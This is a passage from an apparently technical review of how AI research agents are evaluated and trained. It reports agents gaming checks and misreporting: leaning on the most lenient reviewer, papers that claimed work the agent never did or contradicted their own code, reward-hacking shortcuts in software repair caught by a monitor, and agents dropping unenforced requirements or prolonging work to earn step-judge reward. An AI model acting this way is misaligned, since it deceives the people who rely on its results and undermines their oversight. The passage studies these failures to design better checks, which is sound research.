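Some research ends in an explanation that no test can check, so people who know the subject must make the final judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers grade agents' attempts at the same questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data encounters data unlike its training data.

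Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to language models and additional credits for experiments. The agents completed the engineering almost without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals inside the tabular model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. A test of the code couldn't have caught this mistake, because the experiments ran correctly and the error was in the conclusion.

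The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. These are serious sources of bias, and two papers are a very small sample. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses, and the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision.

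However, that AI reviewer may not be a useful check. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight, although the other tools were much more critical. An agent that can choose among several checks may learn to rely on the most lenient one.

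*Into the Unknown* uses experts earlier. The scientist behind each of its 15 problems specified in advance what a successful follow-up paper must show. A language model turned these requirements into detailed conditions, which the scientists then edited. The conditions cover honesty, completeness and scientific success. The agents could read the requirements before they started, so they can't have failed because of a hidden criterion.

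Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. The judge found a breach of the honesty conditions in 114 papers, most often a mismatch between the paper and its code, numbers that contradicted the records, or claims about work that the agent hadn't done. But 128 papers lacked required files or records, while only 83 missed the scientific targets, so the zero result reflects strict reporting requirements as well as poor science.

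Requiring a paper to meet every condition also makes the result sensitive to grading errors. If a perfect paper has to meet 50 conditions and the judge has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly failing each one, the paper passes only about 36 per cent of the time. The benchmark's developers had the judge grade each paper four times and required three favourable verdicts on each condition. This reduces random errors but doesn't remove mistakes the judge makes every time.

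The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and met the most conditions. The developers compared its verdicts with criticisms from the scientists, who each read three anonymous papers. Its verdicts matched all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, but only about 80 per cent of the comments on major weaknesses and 69 per cent of those on quality and impact. These percentages are averages over papers and include only comments that the conditions covered.

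These figures support using the judge to check specific requirements. However, none of the papers in the comparison came from GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison couldn't show whether the judge favours its own work. No paper passed the benchmark either, so nobody has tested whether the judge can recognize a success.

### Peer review

Peer review reaches more papers than an author's detailed assessment can, but reviewers usually know less about the exact question and spend less time on it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a team of AI agents. Three failed while the agents were running or evaluating experiments. The fourth led to a paper about why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training doesn't work well.

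Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted this paper and 47 others from 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human expert assessed the paper, and the organizers also audited its code. The human and two of the AI reviewers each gave it a 4, a borderline acceptance. The third AI reviewer gave it a 6 and found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer noted the paper's narrow scope and its comparisons with mostly simple alternatives.

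The acceptance is evidence that this paper met the conference's standard. It is much weaker evidence that the agents can do research reliably, since they failed in three of four attempts and had human help. Trehan and Chopra ended most failed experiments themselves and toned down exaggerated claims in the paper. They reported all four attempts, but a developer could easily publish only the success. If each weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

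Reviewers also disagree about papers written by people. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two separate committees. According to the summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A trainer who used acceptance as a reward would therefore often be rewarding luck, and perhaps also skill at writing papers that reviewers like.

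### Testing whether a high score reflects a discovery

Even an accurate score doesn't show where a result came from. If the agent in the 48-hour project submits an excellent design, it may have learned something from its 40 experiments, or its language model may have been able to produce a similar design from the start. Ning and colleagues propose the Discovery Certification Protocol to distinguish between these possibilities.

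Before the agent begins, the auditors record which model it uses, what information and budget it has, and how they will score the result. They also set the smallest improvement that will count and keep the final test data hidden. The agent then does its research and commits to one result before anyone sees its final score.

The protocol next puts the result through up to three gates:

1. The auditors compare the result with a baseline on the hidden data. The lower confidence limit of the improvement has to reach the agreed minimum.
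2. New agents with the same model and budget try to match the score without doing the research. They receive the starting information and every web page that the original agent saw, but not its research history or any new measurements. They may use any valid method. If one of them comes within a small agreed margin of the original score, the discovery claim fails.
3. In an optional further test, pairs of agents continue from the same point in the project. One agent in each pair receives real experimental feedback and the other receives neutral messages. A sufficiently large difference shows that the feedback helped. A separate set of tasks checks that the neutral messages don't themselves affect performance.

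At the second gate, the number of new agents determines how much a lack of matches proves. If each agent has a probability p of matching the result, the chance that none of n independent agents does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The protocol finds the value of p at which this chance equals a chosen error rate α:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 96 agents and α = 0.01, the limit is 0.047. The auditors can then claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that a new agent would match the result less than about 5 per cent of the time. They could still miss a rare alternative. If each agent had a 1 per cent chance of matching the result, there would still be a 38 per cent chance that all 96 failed.

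Ning and colleagues applied the protocol to two small projects with real data. In one, an agent studied how four on-off choices in data processing affected predictions about yachts. The agent received results for two of the 16 possible combinations, measured eight more and predicted the remaining six. Its completed table scored 0.77 out of 1 for estimating the effects of the choices. None of the 96 new agents reached the required 0.72, and the best scored 0.46. A similar project with radar data also produced no matches in 96 attempts.

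The second gate was fairly easy to pass here because the original agent's table contained ten real measurements, while the new agents had only two and had to guess the rest. The result shows that the measurements were useful, but not that the agent had an unusual insight. The protocol can also reject a claim, as in a development run on a packing problem where a new agent found two valid solutions that reached the target.

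Success was also hard to repeat. When Ning and colleagues gave new agents real feedback, 9 of 30 reached the original level in the yacht project and 16 of 30 in the radar project. With neutral messages, none of 30 did in either project. The 99 per cent confidence intervals were too wide to meet the protocol's threshold, and the checks on the neutral messages were incomplete or inconclusive, so Ning and colleagues classified both results at the third gate as inconclusive. They also ran the audits themselves, whereas a formal certificate would require an independent authority.

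For the 48-hour project, this approach would take 468 days on one cluster. The 96 new agents wouldn't run any experiments, but engineers would have to train each of their designs at full size to score it. The third gate would add 60 designs from 30 pairs, bringing the total to 156 runs of three days each. Disproving a discovery could take far less work than supporting one, because auditors could stop as soon as one agent matched the result.

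### Whether a fixed check can last

All of these checks might become less useful as agents improve. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model it trains becomes more capable. It reasons that people can't fully specify what they want, so any test or judge measures only an approximation of it, and training teaches the model to do well on that approximation. A stronger model can find more ways to do so without doing what people intended. Developers therefore have to keep improving the check along with the model.

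The Qwen Team supports this argument with an experiment on software repair. Tests decided whether an agent had fixed a fault, but agents sometimes found an existing solution instead of working one out. They did this in 4.3 per cent of the training attempts analysed. Those attempts passed 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent overall, so ordinary training would have rewarded the shortcut.

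The team then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalized known shortcuts. After each training interval, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring patterns to the monitor. The table gives the average results on three sets of programming tasks.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
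| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| **Total that passed the tests** | **68.8%** | **61.1%** |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The monitor's verdicts favor the model trained with it, but those verdicts were also used in the training, so that model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor can't detect. Because the experiment compared an updated monitor only with no monitor at all, it shows that monitoring can help but not how much of the benefit came from the updates.

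Some checks test a property directly instead of approximating it. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes agents that improved programs for the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. A proposed solution is easy to check by inserting the values, and a wrong one fails however capable the agent is. The researchers built their verifier by hand before the agents started, and it protected the programs' correctness throughout.

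This reply limits the argument to properties that people can't define exactly. Users of such programs also want them to be fast on practical problems, and a developer has to choose formulas for measuring speed. Agents could become very good at those formulas but much worse at others. The developer could regularly replace the formulas while keeping the correctness check unchanged.

Where the check has to change, better models may help to build it. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents write verifiers for new tasks. This is difficult because the attempts to be judged don't exist yet. On one set of tasks, its verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.73 for the strongest alternative. The comparison treats the official verdicts as correct, though some may be wrong.

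Updating a check can also make it worse. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the verifier independent of the model that chooses actions and testing every change on separate cases before adopting it. Developers also save cases where the verifier and the benchmark disagree. In open-ended research, those cases need outside labels, which may again require an expert or another full-scale run.

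The slowness of research offers some protection. If developers keep the final check out of training and use it only occasionally, a policy has little opportunity to learn the check's weaknesses. Fifteen pass-or-fail results contain at most 15 bits of information. But a language model may already have learned a good deal about what reviewers like from the papers and reviews in its training data.

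## Experiments that compare dense and final feedback

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that models trained on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained on individual steps, and needed less labelling. But the models needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to keep mistakes out of their reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a reward model on 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When choosing among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. But when DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, it rewarded correct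 final answers and did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. Its researchers expected the model to exploit them during large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken more resources.

Dense feedback did better in a later comparison of search agents. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained ReasonRAG, an agent that decides when to look something up and when to answer, on preferences between single steps. With 5,000 training questions, it outperformed Search-R1, an agent trained with feedback on its final answers to 90,000 questions. But ReasonRAG's training took more computation than the number of questions suggests, because a tree search explored many continuations of each question to produce the preferences. The two agents also used different training methods. The result of such a comparison can therefore depend on whether it holds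 the number of questions, the computation or the training method equal.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares dense and final feedback in several ways, using 1,668 training runs of six small language models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers wrote down their main hypotheses before each study. To compute the dense reward from Monte Carlo continuations, they cut each solution at five points, had the model finish it four times from each cut, and credited each of the six segments with the change in success rate. The trainer added this credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

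After the same number of updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 1.5 percentage points more accurate when trained with the dense reward than with final rewards alone. But the continuations made up 91 per cent of all the text the model generated. With the same number of tokens, GRPO on final rewards completed 584 updates, while training with the dense reward completed only 50 and produced a model that was 14.3 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on final rewards.

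Comparing by token count exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a computer can generate continuations in large batches and never has to train on them. The same number of tokens took 0.14 hours with the dense reward and 0.43 hours without it. At equal training time, the dense reward was 7.8 points behind.

Using fewer continuations reduced the compute needed without adding much noise. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy from GRPO on final rewards for twelve new pairs of runs.

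| Continuations from each cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

These comparisons stopped early, when the faster method had used up its tokens. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a further study in which four dense methods got as much training time as GRPO needed to spend its whole budget. All four still had average accuracy 1.1 to 5.2 points below GRPO's. One of the two closest methods used a single continuation from each cut. Its confidence interval ran from 2.8 points behind GRPO to 0.5 points ahead, so it may have been about as good. The other made four updates from each batch of attempts.

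The result may not hold for other training set-ups. VinePPO, an earlier method that also uses Monte Carlo continuations, outperformed GRPO. It ran nine continuations at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task. Solutions in the new study were also limited to 768 tokens, so credit for the final reward had to be divided among relatively few steps. The theorem of Jia and colleagues also suggests that final rewards can be enough in some settings.

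A learned critic takes much less compute than continuations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple critic to predict success from the language model's internal state. Subtracting its prediction from the final reward, as a baseline, raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the same number of tokens. Crediting each segment with the change in the prediction made no clear difference (−0.4 points, with an interval that included zero). The critic increased training time by about a quarter, and when training time was equal, both versions scored slightly below GRPO.

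### When the final check is the main expense

Checking the answer to a mathematics problem takes almost no compute, so nearly all the compute in these training runs went to generating text and updating the model. In research, a final check may take more resources than everything before it. This might reverse the result, since dense feedback could then make better use of each check.

Counting final checks makes the result worse for Monte Carlo continuations, because each continuation needs its own check. With five cuts and four continuations from each, an attempt needs up to 21 checks instead of one. At equal numbers of checks, GRPO could make 21 updates for every update with the dense reward, compared with about 12 at equal numbers of tokens.

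A critic or a step judge adds no final checks and little other overhead, so a fair comparison would use an equal number of final checks. For a critic, that means roughly an equal number of updates. On that basis, the two critics in this study range from 0.4 points behind to 0.7 points ahead.

When final checks are expensive, cost is therefore no longer a reason to avoid learned step scores, but the scores still might not help. The benefit could be larger in a project with 40 experiments, where the final result gives less information about each step. It could also be smaller, because the critic would have far fewer final results to learn from. The mathematics experiments can't show which is true.

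Another way to save final checks is to choose better tasks. Singh and colleagues used a critic to predict the success rate on 24 candidate problems, then trained mainly on those with predicted rates closest to one half, to avoid groups that produce no update. The prediction takes one pass through the model per candidate and generates no text. With equal tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. With equal training time, it rose by 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains also appeared on new test problems.

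The other four models showed no clear gain on the same range of problems. Choosing tasks this way always produced more groups with both successes and failures, but that didn't predict where accuracy would rise. Accuracy mostly rose where the model would have failed on more than half of the candidates, and there the selection moved training towards easier problems. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO gave nearly the same accuracy, and longer training removed most of the difference.

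Research tasks often have low success rates, so selecting them this way may help. Avoiding a group of eight failures would save eight full-scale runs. But the developer would need a large supply of possible tasks and a critic that can tell hopeless tasks from merely difficult ones.

### Testing a reward without a full training run

Comparisons like these take hundreds of runs, so a developer might want to test a dense reward with less compute. A gradient test computes the update u that the reward would produce from a fixed batch of attempts, then compares u with h, a separate estimate of the parameter change that would raise accuracy fastest.

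One version measures the angle between u and h. Singh and colleagues first removed the part of u that a trainer could also achieve by giving whole solutions different weights, which left only the contribution of the step scores. They removed the same part from h and calculated the cosine of the angle between the remainders. A cosine of 1 means the remainders point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The Monte Carlo reward had an average cosine of 0.84. When they shuffled its scores among the steps of each solution, the cosine was close to zero, as it should be.

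The reward nevertheless did not improve training in a separate study with a higher learning rate. With a small weight, it changed the result by no more than 3 points after the same number of updates. With a weight of 5, it lowered the result by 12.4 points. During training with that weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent while the cosine stayed between 0.969 and 1.

The test couldn't have revealed the problem with the heavy weight, because the cosine measures only the update's direction. When the researchers remove everything that reweights whole solutions, they also remove GRPO's own contribution, leaving only the step reward multiplied by its weight. Multiplying the step reward by 5 makes the update longer but doesn't change its direction. The heavily weighted policy moved about 30 times as far from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the policies with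 small weights. Its word choices also became much more random. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimization, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

A second test also takes noise into account. A step of size η along the update changes accuracy by approximately

η⟨u, h⟩ − (L/2) η² ‖u‖²

The first term is the gain from moving in a useful direction. The second is the loss from moving too far, where L describes how quickly the benefit of that direction runs out. Averaging over batches and choosing the best η gives an expected gain proportional to

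(E⟨u, h⟩)² / E‖u‖²

The measure is high when updates point in a useful direction on average, and low when they vary a lot from batch to batch. With four continuations from each cut, the Monte Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token figure was 0.27 with two continuations and 0.45 with one. These per-token figures correctly predicted that all three versions would perform worse than GRPO when given the same number of tokens, and how the three would rank.

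The test was less good at predicting the size of the effects. Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward with half of GRPO's efficiency would need twice as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. They predicted accuracies of 35.9, 31.9 and 27.5 per cent for one, two and four continuations, but the models reached only 34.3, 29.9 and 26.3. Across these rewards and the two critics, the predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high on average, as large as the gains a developer would hope to find. The test describes one ideal step from the initial policy, while training takes many steps of a fixed kind as the policy changes.

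A gradient test can thus rule out a reward that takes far too many resources for what it contributes, but a good result doesn't justify using the reward. In research, h is hard to obtain because estimating it takes many attempts with final results, and the developer was trying to use fewer of those.

### A checker that accepts too much

The same training runs also show how a small flaw in the final check can affect what a model learns. The problems asked for the answer in a marked box. The usual checker used the boxed answer, or the last number in the solution if there was no box. During training, some models gradually stopped boxing their answers.

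When Singh and colleagues switched to a checker that accepted only boxed answers, the models kept boxing their answers and accuracy didn't fall. The drift away from boxed answers was fairly harmless, but it could bias a comparison of training methods in either direction if one produced more of it. The studies that trained with the strict checker rule out this drift as an explanation for their results.

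These checks used no learned model. A policy can still drop a requirement that the program doesn't enforce, even when the reward comes only at the end and from a simple program. A research agent could similarly stop recording its random seeds or failed experiments if its final score doesn't depend on those records.

### Step scores that fade out during training

Editing a film takes dozens of separate actions, unlike writing a mathematics solution, which is done in one uninterrupted piece. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. They made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and reserved six of the films for the final evaluation. In each task, the agent does one stage of an editor's work, either selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them, or adding dialogue, music and transitions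 to an already fixed sequence of pictures.

A step judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each of the agent's turns as +1, 0 or −1. The researchers averaged three such ratings to get a score r and combined it with the final reward:

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ + λ (rᵢ,ₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

Aᵢ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of attempt i. The second term compares the score of turn t with the other attempts' scores at the same turn of the same task, which have mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ. The weight λ determines how much the step scores count.

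In one training run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30, following 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³, where u is the update number. The table compares the second run with GRPO using only the final reward. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the number of turns is the average after training on final rewards.

| Task | Turns | Untrained | Final reward only | With fading step scores |
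|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select shots | 35 | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.804 |
| Order shots | 32 | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Trim shots | 38 | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| Add sound and transitions | 65 | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.293 |
| **All tasks** | **45** | **0.284** | **0.413** | **0.447** |

Most of the overall advantage comes from the longest tasks, where the fading step scores outperformed the final reward by about 45 per cent. On the shorter tasks, the two methods performed similarly.

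With a fixed weight, the overall score was 0.334, well below the result with final rewards alone. The model scored 0.482 on selecting shots, worse than before training. The fixed weight beat final rewards alone only on the longest tasks, where it scored 0.239. After update 30, the judge's scores kept rising while the final scores fell.

The agent had learned to keep working instead of finishing. It used 82 turns on average and reached its turn or text limit in 44.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent after training on final rewards. It looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, which all seem desirable, but it often ran out of turns before committing to a result.

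Extra turns don't add reward by themselves here, unlike the needless checks in the 48-hour project, because the trainer subtracts the average score at each turn. Another possible explanation is that the judge is instructed to give +1 for new information relevant to the task and 0 for routine work with files. An agent that examines one more shot may therefore score higher at a given turn than one that writes out its result.

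Fading out the step scores reduced the share of attempts that ran out of turns or text to 6.2 per cent. Once λ reaches zero, the trainer again rewards only the final result. The earlier step scores can still affect how the policy behaves at the start of this phase, but they no longer reward it for prolonging an attempt. This safeguard is less strict than potential-based shaping, but it works with any kind of step score.

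Zhao and colleagues suggest that final rewards worked poorly on the longest tasks because attempts at them mix good and bad turns, and a final reward doesn't show which turns were which. The judge rated 17 per cent of the untrained model's turns on these tasks as good and 36 per cent as bad. On the other tasks, it rated 43 to 55 per cent as good and only 9 to 12 per cent as bad. However, the same judge supplied the training scores, and the longest tasks differ from the others in much more than their mix of good and bad turns.

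The gain on the longest tasks also depends on a second judge. The final score for sound and transitions comes entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different model from the step judge but from the same developer. Feedback from one judge therefore raised the score that another judge gave, and the two may share preferences. Ratings by professional editors would be stronger evidence. A program alone scores the selection and ordering of shots by comparing them with the released trailer. On these two tasks, the fading step scores lowered the result by 0.017 on one and raised it by 0.052 on the other.

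Each result also comes from a single training run. The run with fading scores started from the fixed-weight run at update 20, so the two shared any luck up to that point. The researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. Developers of a new research agent would have to judge when to reduce it from final results, which would arrive days late in the 48-hour project.

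Even more frequent feedback didn't help in this study. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to match, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that saw information the trained model didn't. When the copy saw reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, about the same as without training. When it saw another model's suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044, the agent's average attempt shrank from 42 turns to 12, and the agent almost stopped reasoning. These runs used one attempt per task instead of eight, so the comparison with GRPO is not exact.

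### Measured progress on research tasks

In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) directly trained a model to decide which experiment to run next, a decision that mathematics and film editing don't require. In their system, MIRA, one model reads a summary of the project so far and either writes instructions for the next investigation or ends the project. A second agent carries out the instructions and records what it found. The researchers trained only the first model, Qwen3.6-27B, which makes at most 20 of these decisions per project.

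The proxy reward is a measurement, such as the current error on data that the agent may use during the project. A fixed formula, set before training, converts it into a quality q between 0 and 1. The reward for an investigation is the increase in the best quality so far:

rₜ = max(q₀, …, qₜ) − max(q₀, …, qₜ₋₁)

If the quality starts at 0.2 and three investigations take it to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.2. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the best quality and the starting quality. The agent isn't rewarded twice for the same improvement, so repeating a confirmed experiment earns nothing. The total would be the same if the agent received the whole reward at the end, so the dense reward changes when the agent learns of its progress but not what it is trying to maximize.

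The learned part is the critic, which receives the same summary as the policy before each decision and assigns probabilities to eleven possible values of the remaining improvement, from 0 to 1. Its forecast helps to assign credit but doesn't replace the measured reward. In the main training run, the parameter λ of generalized advantage estimation is 0.9975 for a project of 20 decisions, so the trainer relies almost entirely on the actual return and uses the critic almost only as a baseline.

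The gold evaluation takes place after submission, and the agent never sees it during the project. Its relation to the proxy differs between the four kinds of task.

| Task | Proxy during the project | Gold evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Find an equation that fits data | Error on visible validation data | Error of at most 10 per cent at every point in a hidden test set |
| Discover a physical law in a simulated world | Fit to the movements observed so far | Fit to new movements, and an explanation that a language model accepts |
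| Improve a small neural network | Score after a short training run | Score after retraining five times under harder conditions |
| Work out a network of causes | Errors in the proposed network, compared with the hidden one | Exact recovery of the same hidden network |

Samanta and colleagues trained each policy on 100 projects of one kind, using either the proxy reward or a single reward of 0 or 1 from the gold evaluation. They also varied the critic. "Token regression" predicts a number at every token of a decision, while "step regression" predicts one number for the whole decision. "Step generative" predicts the eleven probabilities for the proxy reward, or the probability of success for the gold reward. These three variants adjust the model separately for the policy and the critic, whereas MIRA-AC uses the same trained model for both.

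The table gives the gold results. For the neural networks, the results are the number of times the trained policy's design beat the untrained policy's in 100 paired comparisons. The other columns give the number of tasks solved out of 100.

| Training reward | Method | Equations | Physical laws | Neural networks | Causal networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained | 50 | 8 | – | 76 |
| Gold | Token regression | 55 | 9 | 49 | 79 |
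| Gold | Step generative | 58 | 9 | 43 | 82 |
| Gold | MIRA-AC | 65 | 6 | 49 | 56 |
| Proxy | Token regression | 55 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| Proxy | Step regression | 50 | 6 | 46 | 84 |
| Proxy | Step generative | 59 | 8 | 53 | 76 |
| Proxy | MIRA-AC | 60 | 10 | 58 | 48 |

Neither reward gave the best results on every task. The gold reward produced the best results on equations, and the proxy produced the best results on physical laws, neural networks and causal networks. When the same method was compared under both rewards, however, the gold reward did better on causal networks in all three cases. On neural networks, the proxy did better in two cases and equally well in the third.

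Most of these differences are small for 100 tasks. If two policies each solve about half, the difference between their counts has a standard error of about 7, so a gap of 5 or 10 tasks could easily be chance. Each row also comes from only one training run per kind of task.

The decline on causal networks is too large to explain that way. MIRA-AC solved 76 tasks before training, but only 48 after training on the proxy and 56 after training on the gold reward. A misleading proxy can't be the cause, because on these tasks the proxy and the gold evaluation use the same hidden network. Step regression also solved 84 tasks with the same proxy. The cause may be the use of one model as both policy and critic, since learning one job can interfere with the other, or it may be an unlucky training run. On average, the MIRA-AC policy trained on the proxy still removed 91 per cent of the errors in an empty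 network, compared with 97 per cent before training. Many of its answers must have been nearly right, which earns most of the proxy reward but doesn't count as a solution.

This decline seems to contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that training MIRA-AC on proxy signals improves gold performance in all four environments. The claim fits another policy, not shown in the table, that Samanta and colleagues trained on a mix of 300 projects about equations, physical laws and neural networks, with none on causal networks. That policy solved 63 equation tasks and 84 causal ones, and won 55 of the 100 comparisons between neural networks. On physical laws, its average quality score rose from 0.21 to 0.30.

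The results on the 84 causal tasks suggest that some of what a policy learns about choosing investigations carries over to another subject. But the policy wasn't entirely new to these tasks, because it started from a critic trained on all four kinds of task, and winning 55 of 100 comparisons could be due to chance. For equations and physical laws, the researchers tested the policy on new attempts at tasks it had trained on, so those results don't show how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

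Training appeared to improve research habits. A language model compared 400 pairs of projects by trained and untrained policies. With training, the share of projects that included an experiment to distinguish competing ideas rose from 16.8 to 28.0 per cent, and the share that kept trying small variations on an unproductive idea fell from 33.5 to 18.8 per cent. These changes alone are weak evidence of better research, because in film editing apparently good habits also became more common while results got worse.

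Samanta and colleagues also let an untrained version of MIRA, using GPT-6 Astra, improve a type of language model for 48 hours. The proxy and the gold evaluation ranked MIRA's design, a competing agent's design and the original in the same order. This agreement is encouraging but not surprising, because the gold evaluation repeated the same kind of measurement on a larger set of texts. The comparison wouldn't detect a problem caused by a change of scale, like the one with experiment 7 in the 48-hour image classifier project. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show when to expect training on a proxy to improve the final outcome, or what happens when the two systematically disagree.

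### Results by task and source of feedback

In all of these experiments, trainers could run the final check on every attempt, which favors final rewards. A trainer of agents for the 48-hour project would have far fewer final results. The studies also tested different sources of dense feedback, so a good result for one source, such as measured progress, is not evidence for another, such as a step judge.

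| Study | Task length | Cost of the final check | Source of the dense signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | A few lines of arithmetic | Almost none | Human labels and models trained on them | Similar answers, but fewer reasoning errors with step feedback |
| Lightman and colleagues | One mathematical solution | Almost none | A step judge trained on human labels | Step judge better at choosing solutions |
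| Zhang and colleagues | Several searches | Almost none | Tree search | Step feedback better with fewer questions, but with a different training method |
| Singh and colleagues | Up to 768 tokens | Almost none | Monte Carlo continuations or a critic | Continuations ahead at equal updates, but no dense method ahead at equal training time |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32 to 65 turns on average | A short program or several calls to a judge | A step judge | Large gain on the longest tasks if the step scores fade out, harm on the others if they don't |
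| Samanta and colleagues | Up to 20 investigations | A hidden test or several small training runs | Measured progress, with a learned critic | Neither reward best throughout, and a large loss for MIRA-AC on causal networks |

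## Testing whether a learned score can be relied on

A developer who plans to use dense feedback on a new kind of research can't tell from experiments on mathematics or film editing whether a particular score will work, so the developer has to test that score. Most developers do some testing, but the test often doesn't match how they then use the score. For example, they may check that a judge agrees with people about a set of finished attempts, then use it to reward an agent whose work changes throughout training.

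Li and colleagues ran a test with hidden answers, and Xu and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy on single steps. Neither result shows whether an agent that earns higher scores does better research. Li and colleagues also compared complete training runs, which is much stronger evidence, but such a comparison needs tasks whose results people can already score.

What a test has to establish depends on how the developer will use the score.

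| Use of the score | What it has to get right | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment | The order of the options at that point in the project | A correlation across many projects |
| Deciding whether to stop a project | The chance of success for projects that have lasted that long | Calibration averaged over all lengths |
| Rewarding an agent in training | The order of attempts by the current policy | Agreement with people on older attempts |
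| Finding faulty steps | The difference between a faulty step and a sound one | The share of faults that the judge flags |

### A typical validation

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to find software tools in a large library and call them in a workable order. A much larger language model judges each finished attempt on whether the answer does everything the task required (quality), whether its claims match what the tools returned (faithfulness) and whether the tools returned enough evidence (utility). This judge scores only the end of an attempt, but its verdict also determines whether the agent gets credit for its intermediate plans.

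The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 reference attempts. The verdicts matched the labels 89 per cent of the time for quality, 83 per cent for faithfulness and 81 per cent for utility. The researchers concluded that the judge provides a reliable reward for reinforcement learning.

With 100 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for agreement run from about 81 to 94 per cent for quality, 74 to 89 for faithfulness and 72 to 87 for utility. The reward depends on all three verdicts, and given the observed agreement rates, the judge could have matched people on all three in as few as 53 or as many as 81 of the attempts. Agreement also depends on the mix of labels. If people had approved the quality of 85 attempts, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 85 per cent of the time.

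A larger sample of the same kind would still leave out most of what happens in training. The agent made about 262,000 attempts over 128 updates, but the comparison didn't include the agent's own later work, so it can't show whether the agent learned to produce answers that the judge overrates. The comparison is also weak evidence about long projects, because the agent could take at most 15 turns.

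The comparison does show that the judge applies its criteria much as people do, so a badly worded prompt or a very weak judge is unlikely. API-Bank provides some evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, because a program compares the agent's calls with known correct ones. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of those calls from 43.5 to 58.0 per cent, although the number of completed tasks rose only from 10 to 12 out of 50. The reward also gave credit for using the tools in a reference solution, so the judge may not be responsible for all of this improvement. The results support using the judge for short tool-use tasks, but not for a 48-hour project.

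### Ranking options at the same point

A score used to choose between experiments has to rank the options available at one point in a project. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a critic could do this. They wanted to train a language model to run the air conditioning of a simulated office by setting seven devices, such as dampers and a fan, every five minutes. They already had a conventional controller whose critic predicted the return for the rest of the day, and they considered using this critic to score the language model's proposals.

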